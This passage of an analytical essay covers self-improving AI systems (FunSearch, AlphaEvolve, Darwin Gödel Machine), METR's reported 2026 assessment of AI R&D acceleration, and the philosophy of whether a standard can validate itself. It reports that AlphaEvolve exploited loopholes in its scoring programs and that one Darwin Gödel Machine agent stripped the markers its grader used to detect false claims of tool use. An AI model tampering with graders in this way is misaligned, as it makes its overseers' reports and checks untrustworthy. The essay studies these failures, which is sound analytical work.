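Outside games, people can often write a program that scores solutions even when they can't find a good solution themselves. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2024) introduced FunSearch, which relies on this. People write the scoring program and a skeleton of a solution with one function missing. FunSearch prompts a language model with a few of the best versions of that function so far, and the model, which doesn't change during the search, writes a new one. The scoring program runs the new version, and FunSearch discards it if the result is invalid or stores it with its score for use in later prompts.

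One task was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Anyone can check such a set by testing its points, without having to trust the language model that helped build it. The score also has no built-in pass mark, so the same evaluator could score a set of 496 points or one of 512.

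AlphaEvolve extended this from single functions to whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

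AlphaEvolve also sped up a computation used to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. The computation became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This closes a loop in the dynamic sense, but the loop is weak because saving 1% on training doesn't lead to another 1% saving, and the benefit reaches AlphaEvolve only when engineers train and install a new model.

An automatic evaluator is only as reliable as its code. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, tried on 67 problems, readily exploited loopholes in the scoring programs, such as tolerances for rounding error, so the researchers had to tighten the checks. This was fairly easy in mathematics, where people look more closely at a suspiciously good answer, but it would be harder where nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

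### Agents that edit themselves under a fixed test

FunSearch keeps its search system fixed, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets that system change too. A coding agent, consisting of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions, proposes edits to its own software. Each new agent is scored on a coding benchmark. An archive keeps every agent that still works, including mediocre ones, because their descendants may include a breakthrough. Agents that score well and have few offspring are more likely to be chosen as the next parent.

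Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added better file-editing tools and had started to generate several solutions and choose among them. Versions of the experiment that lacked either self-modification or the archive did less well.

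Coding suits this method unusually well because an agent that gets better at fixing software should also get better at fixing its own. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), keeps the same basic setup but chooses parents by how well their descendants do, because an agent's own score only weakly predicts this. Its best agent, developed with a small model and then run on a larger one, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite.

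*Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), covers tasks where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at modifying itself. For example, an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers doesn't get better at rewriting software as a result. The experimenters therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program that the agent can rewrite in full. Scores rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether a paper would be accepted and from 0.06 to 0.37 at designing rewards for a simulated robot. The agents also added a lasting memory and records of their past performance, and some of these changes helped in new domains.

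| System | What the agents can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own software, including how they edit it | The benchmark, the language model and the rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Their own software | The benchmark, the language model and a different rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | Their own software, including a separate procedure for making changes | The tasks and scoring, the language model and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |

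So a system can revise a good deal of its own method of improvement under a standard that people set and never change. The runs were short and the benchmarks finite, though, so they can't show whether the method would still work once the agents had solved nearly every task. A standard stays external only if the agents can't interfere with the grading. In a side experiment meant to stop a Darwin Gödel Machine agent from claiming to have used tools it hadn't, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect such claims. Some later systems deliberately let the evaluator change as well.

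### Natural selection and the standards it installs

Evolution has run far longer than any of these experiments. It always favors the organisms that reproduce best, but what it takes to reproduce well changes, partly because of the organisms themselves. When foxes get faster, for example, speed becomes more valuable to hares. So natural selection is an outside standard that changes with the population.

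How much of the improvement depends on that movement? The best evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. They live in flasks with a limited supply of glucose, under conditions that stay as constant as his team can make them. The team also freezes samples, so it can revive the ancestor and let it compete directly with its descendants. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves for average fitness over 50,000 generations:

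$$w(t) = 1 + \frac{at}{t+b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w(t) = (bt+1)^a,$$

with the constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each. The first levels off at $1+a$. The second keeps rising for ever, though more and more slowly, and it fitted the data better. Fitted only to the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later measurements well. No one can prove from a finite run that a ceiling doesn't exist, and the bacteria do alter their flasks a little by releasing substances that others can eat. Still, a nearly constant standard had carried improvement through 50,000 rounds without running out.

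A moving standard doesn't guarantee progress. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) describes a lizard population with three kinds of male. Aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males sneak into the large orange territories and mate there, but blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common and declines when the type that beats it is common, so the population cycles among the three. Each type does beat its rival, but the population is no better at the end of a cycle than at the start. Game-playing programs that train only against their latest opponent can fall into the same pattern, which is one reason to keep training against old opponents too.

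Natural selection is also a slow and wasteful way to improve behaviour, because it weeds out harmful behaviour through the deaths of the animals that engage in it. The psychologist Donald Campbell's *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974) explains that organisms avoid much of this waste by carrying "vicarious selectors", inner standards that stand in for the outer one. Pain stops an animal from doing something harmful long before the harm kills it, and a sweet taste marks food as worth eating before digestion has shown whether it is nourishing. These inner standards guide an animal's behaviour during its life and are themselves shaped by natural selection over many generations. Campbell described a hierarchy of such selectors, each produced by an earlier process of variation and selection.

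Losing one of these selectors is dangerous. *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting themselves as small children. But having an inner standard isn't enough. In *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (Sheffield and Roby, 1950), hungry rats learned to work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them, and they couldn't have detected the mistake from the taste alone.

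The correction comes from outside and can take a very long time. *Major Taste Loss in Carnivorous Mammals* (Jiang, Josue and colleagues, 2012) reports that a gene needed for tasting sugar was broken in seven of the twelve species examined, all seven of them meat-eaters. Once sweetness no longer helped these animals find food, selection stopped preserving the ability to taste it. Hummingbirds regained that ability after their ancestors had lost the usual sweet receptor. *Evolution of Sweet Taste Perception in Hummingbirds by Transformation of the Ancestral Umami Receptor* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) reports that their receptor for savoury tastes changed so that it responds to sugar. This gave the birds a new inner standard suited to living on nectar.

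Campbell's account matters for the eight-step argument because it separates having an internal standard from validating it. The animal applies its own taste, which its lineage produced, but the test of that taste is survival. The animal can rely on its taste for a while because natural selection doesn't have to act on every meal. How long a system can safely rely on an internal standard depends on how quickly its surroundings change and how much damage a wrong standard does between corrections, both of which probably differ between software and hummingbirds.

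### Improvement that speeds up while people set the goals

The largest test of the dynamic sense so far comes from AI companies, whose models now help to build the next ones. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it could examine, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff.

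METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale much as Ho and colleagues propose, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

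METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses how uncertain that share is. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight because it came from informal polls and because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

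Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published scores can also be read less dramatically. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part it could publish. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

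METR lists other reasons why it might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In the other direction, automation may still be increasing, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this finding.

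Before METR's report came out, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He draws on OpenAI's internal figures. Researchers there used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per person as in 2025, and engineers shipped about seven times as much code, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time.

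A doubling of speed and a loop that can't sustain itself are compatible, as a simple model shows. Let $x_t$ be the progress made in round $t$, let $u$ be what people contribute each round, and let each unit of progress add $g$ units to the next round:

$$x_{t+1} = u + g\,x_t.$$

If $g$ is less than one, progress settles at $u/(1-g)$ per round. With $g = 0.5$, that is twice what people would achieve alone. But if the people leave, $u$ becomes zero and, at the same $g$, each round brings half as much progress as the one before. Without people, the loop sustains itself only if $g$ is at least one.

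In this model, if AI caused the whole acceleration, METR's central estimate corresponds to $g = 0.5$, and its range of 1.3 to 3 to values from about 0.23 to 0.67. Ord's 1.4 gives about 0.29. Naam's figure, that the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, gives only 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by 11 to 25%. That looks too pessimistic if METR is right, though his definition of the loop's strength may not match $g$. The model is also crude. Each gain helps only in the following round, as a rough substitute for ideas becoming harder to find, and $g$ is held constant. If $g$ grows as AI models improve, it could reach one later even if it is well below one now.

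In the dynamic sense, the evidence shows gains leading to further gains under standards that people set, but it doesn't yet show that these gains are enough on their own. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

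The continuing need for people in these companies doesn't by itself support the claim about self-made standards, because people there also rescue failed tasks, decide how to spend computing power and choose what to work on. Naam's figures concern reliability and the pace of experiments, and a system could overcome both limits while people still wrote every test. METR's result also leaves open whether writing standards will become the bottleneck, because it measures progress on well-specified tasks, for which good outside standards are easiest to produce.

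## Whether a standard can vouch for itself

If nobody outside a system checks its standard, the system must check it, and it needs a standard to do so. Using the standard being checked seems circular, and using another raises the question of who checked that one. Philosophers have discussed this problem since antiquity, mostly in connection with human knowledge. Some concluded that nobody can know anything. Others think that people have only ever had careful circular reasoning to rely on, and that it works fairly well.

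### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century AD, set out the problem in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. People disagree about what is true, so they need a criterion, a way of telling true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about the criterion. To settle that disagreement they would need a criterion they already accept, and they can't have one until they have settled it. Someone who assumes a criterion gives the others no reason to adopt it, and someone who supports it with a second criterion will need a third to support the second.

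The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm brought the problem back into modern debate. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, a lecture first published in 1973, Chisholm (1982) borrows Descartes's example of sorting a barrel of apples. To remove the bad apples, you need a way of recognising them. But to know that it works, you seem to need some apples you already know to be good or bad. Chisholm turns this into two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide, in a particular case, whether we know? We seem unable to answer either question without first answering the other.

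According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he saw only three possible responses:

- *Particularism* starts from cases. We know some things already, such as that we have hands, and we can use them to work out and test a criterion.
- *Methodism* starts from a criterion, such as "knowledge comes from the senses", and uses it to decide the cases.
- *Scepticism* holds that we can't answer either question without the other, so we can't answer them at all.

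Chisholm was a particularist. He thought methodists had no good way to choose their criterion and often ended up denying things everyone plainly knows. But he admitted that particularists assume what the sceptic questions, and he didn't think anyone could avoid doing so.

Suppose a teacher has a marking rubric and forty essays that she and her colleagues agree are good or bad. If the rubric gives the good essays low marks, she rejects it if she is a particularist, but if she is a methodist she keeps it and changes her mind about the essays. As a particularist she can therefore find fault with the rubric, but she has no way to show that the teachers share a prejudice. Methodism could reveal the prejudice, but it doesn't let her count anything as evidence against the rubric. Early thermometer makers made progress despite a practical version of this circle, in which they had no agreed temperatures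 to test their instruments against.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Particularists need to explain how someone can know anything before having a criterion, and reliabilism offers an explanation. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. Sankey's *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium* combines this kind of view with Chisholm's particularism. If eyesight is in fact reliable, people can learn about the world by looking and investigate their eyesight later.

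Jonathan Vogel argued in 2000 that reliabilism makes this later investigation far too easy. In his example, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. She reasons as follows:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Going by the gauge, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the reading matches the tank.
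4. She records a success and does the same on many other days, with different readings.
5. From her perfect record of successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Most agree that Roxanne hasn't learned anything about her gauge, but disagree about where she went wrong. Her eyesight is reliable, and so is the gauge. Step 3 is a simple deduction, and step 5 is the same kind of generalisation that scientists make.

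Vogel argues that reliabilism must be false because every step is legitimate under reliabilism, but the conclusion is not legitimate. His objection rests on step 2, where, according to reliabilism, Roxanne knows how much fuel she has just because the gauge happens to work.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. He calls this "basic knowledge". Forbidding it would stop Roxanne at step 2 but bring back Sextus' problem, because nobody could learn anything from a source without first checking it with another. Cohen therefore allows a form of basic knowledge and places the mistake at a later step. *Easy knowledge*, Peter Markie's reply to Cohen, explains that on Cohen's view basic knowledge can't combine with knowledge of one's own beliefs to provide inductive evidence, which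 would block step 5.

Blocking the induction isn't enough. Titelbaum (2010) points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that Roxanne might know from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading would then "prove" that it is always right, without step 5. Cohen's solution also restricts when people can gain knowledge by deduction, which may deal with this case. Markie thinks neither restriction is necessary and doubts that the original case is possible as Cohen describes it.

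Reliabilists could accept bootstrapping as harmless or deny that reliabilism permits it. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, thinks the denial is more promising, because Vogel's reasons for dismissing it aren't convincing. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to save reliabilism. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge inadequate. Titelbaum discusses James Van Cleve's reply that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism, so people have to choose the lesser evil.

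The outcome of this argument matters less to someone who wants to know whether a standard is any good. Even a reliabilist who accepts Roxanne's conclusion does so only because the gauge works. If the gauge were broken, Roxanne would go through the same five steps and record the same successes, so nobody could tell from her notebook whether the gauge worked.

### Could the check have failed?

Titelbaum's diagnosis begins with this symmetry. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if, before it begins, the investigator

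- has no justification for the claim,
- knows that by some particular later time she will still have no justification for denying it, and
- knows that if the claim is true, she will have justification for it by then.

In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any, and by inventing convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king learns nothing about the rumour from them, because he would have heard the same sort of stories either way. Roxanne is in the same position if she knows in advance how she will reason. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification can allow such an investigation to succeed, with a few exceptions for cases such as memory loss.

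Vogel had anticipated a simpler version of this complaint and rejected it, because a person knows that she is conscious even though her way of knowing it couldn't give any other answer. Titelbaum replies that nobody starts investigating whether she is conscious without already having justification for believing that she is, so this case fails his first condition.

His definition of a no-lose investigation also excludes some honest searches that can confirm a claim but never refute it. Someone who tests whole numbers one after another for some property might find one that has it, but she will never finish checking them all and show that none does. Her search is excluded because she can't name a date by which she would have found such a number if it existed.

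Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a check is worth. Let $R$ be the claim that the gauge is reliable and $E$ the result of the check. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\text{not }R\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \text{not }R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds, before the check, that the gauge is reliable, and the middle fraction is the factor by which the check should change them. Roxanne records a match every day whether or not the gauge works, so both probabilities in the middle fraction are one, and even a thousand days of matches leave the odds unchanged.

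Now suppose she uses a dipstick that agrees with a reliable gauge 95% of the time and with a faulty one 20% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 4.75, so three independent agreements multiply them by about 107. A single disagreement divides them by 16. But if whoever marked the dipstick copied the marks from the gauge, the two would agree whether or not the gauge was reliable, and the dipstick would provide no more evidence than the notebook.

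The gauge can also provide evidence against itself. If the needle jumps from full to empty while the car is parked, Roxanne has good reason to distrust the gauge just from reading it. She can detect random faults this way, but not every kind. If the gauge always read half a tank too high, the needle would never jump, and she would find out only when the engine stopped.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains. People would notice if their vision were randomly unreliable, because they would have masses of inconsistent beliefs, but they might never notice if it were systematically wrong. Comparing a grader with itself can likewise reveal noise in its scores but not a steady bias.

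### When there is no dipstick

Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but any check on perception as a whole relies on perception. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check the report is to look. A photograph would also help, but somebody has to look at it, and if another machine reads the photograph, somebody has to read its output.

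Alston considers the simplest argument for trusting the senses, which is their track record. Someone checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But people can find out whether those beliefs were true only by relying on perception. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. He thinks it probably affects every argument for the reliability of perception, and arguments for the reliability of memory, introspection and reasoning as well.

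Alston then argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that their eyes are reliable. Then they can be justified in accepting the premises, and can infer the conclusion by ordinary induction. If they needed prior justification for trusting their eyes, he says, they would also need justification for trusting whatever supplied it, and so on without end.

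The circularity has two drawbacks. The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person won't accept the premises. The circularity also rules out what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which someone defends a belief, then defends everything she used in the defence, and so on until nothing is left undefended. Within a few steps she has to assume what she set out to show. People can make any one belief as secure as they like, but they can't do this for all their beliefs at once.

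Alston separates being justified in a belief from showing that it is justified. A system with an excellent standard might be entirely justified in trusting it. But validating the standard means showing that this trust is justified, and a circular track record doesn't help with that. Alston conceded this in a later book, quoted in the encyclopedia article on epistemic circularity. If crystal balls were reliable, people could use them to build up an impressive track record for crystal balls. The argument therefore doesn't separate sources that deserve trust from those that don't, and Alston compared it to offering "a stone instead of bread". The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid had argued more bluntly that it is useless to ask a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes in either case.

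Some philosophers answer that people don't have to justify their most basic assumptions. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared these assumptions to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to assume without evidence that perception is reliable, because nobody could investigate anything otherwise. This may be a good reason to keep using our senses, but, as critics have pointed out, it isn't a reason to think they are accurate.

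Some circularity is unavoidable when we check perception as a whole, or logic, but that doesn't justify accepting it in most of the standards that matter here. A model that grades essays or a test suite that grades programs is more like a fuel gauge, because people can compare its results with something else.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

A well-known example of a worthless check comes from section 265 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where someone wants to justify his translation of a word by looking it up in a dictionary that exists only in his imagination. Wittgenstein allows that people sometimes check one memory against another. A traveller who isn't sure when a train leaves might try to picture the page of the timetable. But this helps only if he remembers the page correctly and can test that memory too. Otherwise, Wittgenstein says, he is like a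 man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

Extra copies of a newspaper have some use. If the football score is smudged in one, another will have it. Comparing copies can reveal a fault in one of them, but not a mistake by the reporter. Asking a language model the same question fifty times is useful in a similar way. If the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, and the most common answer may well be better than a single try. Even if all fifty agree, they may share a mistake.

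In section 258, Wittgenstein raises a more drastic worry. Someone keeps a diary about a private sensation and writes "S" whenever it occurs. He has no definition of "S" and nothing to compare today's sensation with except his impression that it is the same as before. Wittgenstein thinks the diarist therefore has no criterion of correctness. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so it makes no sense to talk about being right. Philosophers still dispute whether this argument works for sensations, partly because it seems to set a high standard for memory.

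The objection applies more clearly to a system that can redefine its own target. The newspaper's reader is investigating a real question badly, since the reported event either happened or didn't. But if a system's target is whatever its current standard rewards, the standard can't be wrong, and the system could validate any standard by adopting it. So we can ask whether a self-made standard is correct only if there is a target that doesn't change whenever the standard does.

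### How people revise standards from within

Despite these difficulties, people seem able to improve a standard without borrowing a better one. They have revised their ideas of good evidence, good reasoning and fair treatment many times without anyone giving them the answers, and several philosophers have tried to explain how.

G. W. F. Hegel claimed in the introduction to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that consciousness supplies its own standard. Anyone who claims to know a thing distinguishes the thing as she takes it to be from the thing as it really is. Her idea of how it really is serves as the standard for the rest of her view, so she can compare the two without outside help. If they don't match, she tries to correct what she believes. But her idea of how the thing really is belonged to the same view, so it changes too, and the failed comparison therefore tests the standard as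 well as her knowledge.

Hegel's first example is the view that the surest knowledge is direct contact with whatever is here and now. Someone who holds this view, asked at night what "now" is, might answer, "Now is night." If they write that down and read it again at noon, it is no longer true. The word "now" still applies, but it applies to any moment at all. The view fails by its own standard, because its holder wanted to hold on to one particular moment and could only put something general into words.

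So Hegel's procedure can show that a standard is faulty, but only when a view conflicts with itself. An idea of a thing may be wrong in the same way as the beliefs people compare with it, so that no conflict appears. It is also debatable how far consciousness tests itself in this example, since the note went out of date when the sun came up. And a changed criterion needn't be a better one. Hegel believed that each failure was specific enough to lead to a better successor, but he also wrote that this connection arises behind the back of the consciousness that goes through it, so only the philosopher following the whole sequence can see it as progress.

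In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what could justify the rules of logic and induction, and answered that people adjust their rules and their particular inferences to each other. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls applied the same idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*. He left out judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

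Revising rules and judgements in light of each other is a compromise between what Chisholm called particularism and methodism. If the teacher's rubric gives a low mark to a two-page essay she thinks is brilliant, she can change the rubric or decide that the essay is less good than she thought. But she will discover a problem only if a rule and a judgement conflict. If she and everyone she consults like long essays, and the rubric rewards length, the rubric will agree with their judgements and she won't find out if that preference is mistaken.

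Richard Brandt, a critic of reflective equilibrium, complained that the method might only rearrange people's prejudices. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people would still accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of red makes black more likely, after thinking carefully about both the rule and the cases. By Goodman's account the fallacy would then be justified for them, even though records of actual spins would show it to be wrong. Defenders can bring in more material, such as probability theory or psychology, to give people more chances to find a conflict, but this helps less if the new material contains the same mistakes.

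Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can never take it apart in dry dock and start again from the best materials. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. Neurath counted observation reports among the planks, so people may reject a report that conflicts with everything else they believe.

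His picture fits Alston's result well, since it allows people to question anything but never everything at once. But when beliefs and observations conflict, it is hard to decide which to give up, and people who always reject the awkward observation can keep any standard they like. Moritz Schlick, a member of the same circle of philosophers in Vienna, objected in 1934 that if coherence were all that mattered, a well-made fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. Real sailors have less of this problem, because a rotten plank lets in water whatever they think of it. The comparison therefore makes the method look safer than it is, unless people revising their beliefs are also unable to explain away awkward observations.

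### When a bad standard passes its own test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, defends this kind of self-examination in a 2008 essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks why he should trust his own brain, or the rule that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. He answers that he should investigate both as he would anything else, by looking at how well they have worked and how they came about. He has to use his present brain to do this, and even if he decided to trust a computer instead, he would be using that brain to decide.

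Yudkowsky contrasts this with a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first is that everything on the sheet is true, and the second is that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Anyone who believes the first has to believe the second, but nothing about how the sheet came to exist connects it to helium. His test is whether a plausible causal story explains how a belief came to match the world. He thinks human reasoning passes, because natural selection would have removed brains that were completely unsuited to reasoning.

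Yudkowsky's procedure can lead someone to reject the standard they are using. He points out that people who lose their religion notice from within their faith that prayers go unanswered, or that parts of the story don't make sense on its own terms, without first switching to a neutral way of thinking. Evidence against a holy book's other claims also counts against its claim to be trustworthy. For Yudkowsky, the important thing is that everything should be open to question.

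One of his own examples shows that this isn't enough. He imagines minds that expect the future to be unlike the past. If you ask them why they keep using a rule that has never worked, they reply that it has never worked before, so it is bound to work now.

The numbers are easy to compare. A simple rule for ordinary learners, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, says that after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

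$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The reversed rule puts $f+1$ in the numerator instead. Suppose an ordinary learner looks back at 98 predictions, all correct. By Laplace's rule, her next prediction has a 99% chance of being right. A reversed learner looks back just as honestly at 98 predictions, all wrong, and by his own rule his next prediction also has a 99% chance of being right.

The reversed learner's check could have failed. If all 98 of his predictions had been correct, his rule would have given the next one only a 1% chance of being correct. But for a check to support a standard, it must also be more likely to fail when the standard is bad than when it is good, which is what the middle fraction in the calculation about Roxanne's gauge measures. His check is more likely to fail when the standard is good, because the worse he predicts, the higher the chance his rule gives his next prediction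 of being correct.

Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would move such a mind, and that most minds put together at random and then made consistent would be consistently wrong. He thinks human minds differ from these because they were shaped by natural selection. That history is evidence from outside the loop in one sense, since natural selection didn't depend on anyone's opinion about which brains were reliable. People still have to use their brains to learn about it, but the evidence for evolution comes from fossils, genes and living animals, and it could have turned out differently.

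### Examination without self-approval

Yudkowsky admits that he has no formal rule for separating good loops from bad ones and relies on common sense. The cases above suggest a partial rule. A standard can be used to look for faults in itself, but its approval counts as evidence in its favour only to the extent that the search was likely to find any faults that existed. Mathematical logic has exact results about a related limit on what a formal system can prove about itself.

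Suppose a system reviews its own rubric for contradictions and for cases where the rubric gives results the system can't accept. The review raises an alarm for 30% of bad rubrics and 5% of good ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the rubric is bad by six, but a clean result multiplies the odds that it is good by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A second review by the same method adds even less, because it will probably miss whatever the first one missed.

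The review is useful because it catches 30% of bad rubrics, but the system needs outside evidence to learn that rate. It can't use the rubric to grade the rubric's own reviews, so someone has to test the review on rubrics whose faults are known by other means.

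## What logic allows a system to prove about its own changes

Proof seems to let a system check for itself that a rewrite is better, without trying the new version on test problems or asking anyone's opinion. But theorems from the 1930s and 1950s limit what such a system can prove, and more recent results set related limits on automatic tests and rewards.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

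Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), describes a theoretical program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms, written by people, that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own starting code
- what the designers know about the environment, including how uncertain they are
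- the costs and rewards of events
- the utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing.

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s,\mathrm{Env}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{m} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s,\mathrm{Env}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $\mathrm{Env}$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and the machine's life runs from now, $t$, to its end, $m$. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that

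$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

When it finds both, it runs the rewrite, which can change almost anything, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side takes into account every rewrite the machine might find later, so if the axioms are true, it can't prove the inequality when it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber therefore calls these changes globally optimal. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to prove which is greater. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the change. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

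This optimality covers only rewrites that the machine can prove useful, and in some environments it will never find one. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong about engineering, where people often adopt changes because they worked in trials. His machine can also use trials, by entering its observations into a proof as facts, but it still needs axioms that connect those observations to its future performance.

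The machine also has no way to check whether its utility function is the right one. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds three to the total reward whenever two specific input bits are both 1. The machine could use this axiom to prove that a rewrite will make both bits 1 more often, but it couldn't find out whether the designers were right to reward that. It can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one, so every change depends on the standard that people originally gave it.

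Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, which would be an improvement by its utility function.

His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. For the changes to be real improvements, the axioms must also be true, and consistent axioms can be false. If an axiom says that a battery lasts ten hours when it lasts two, the machine may prove that a disastrous plan is excellent.

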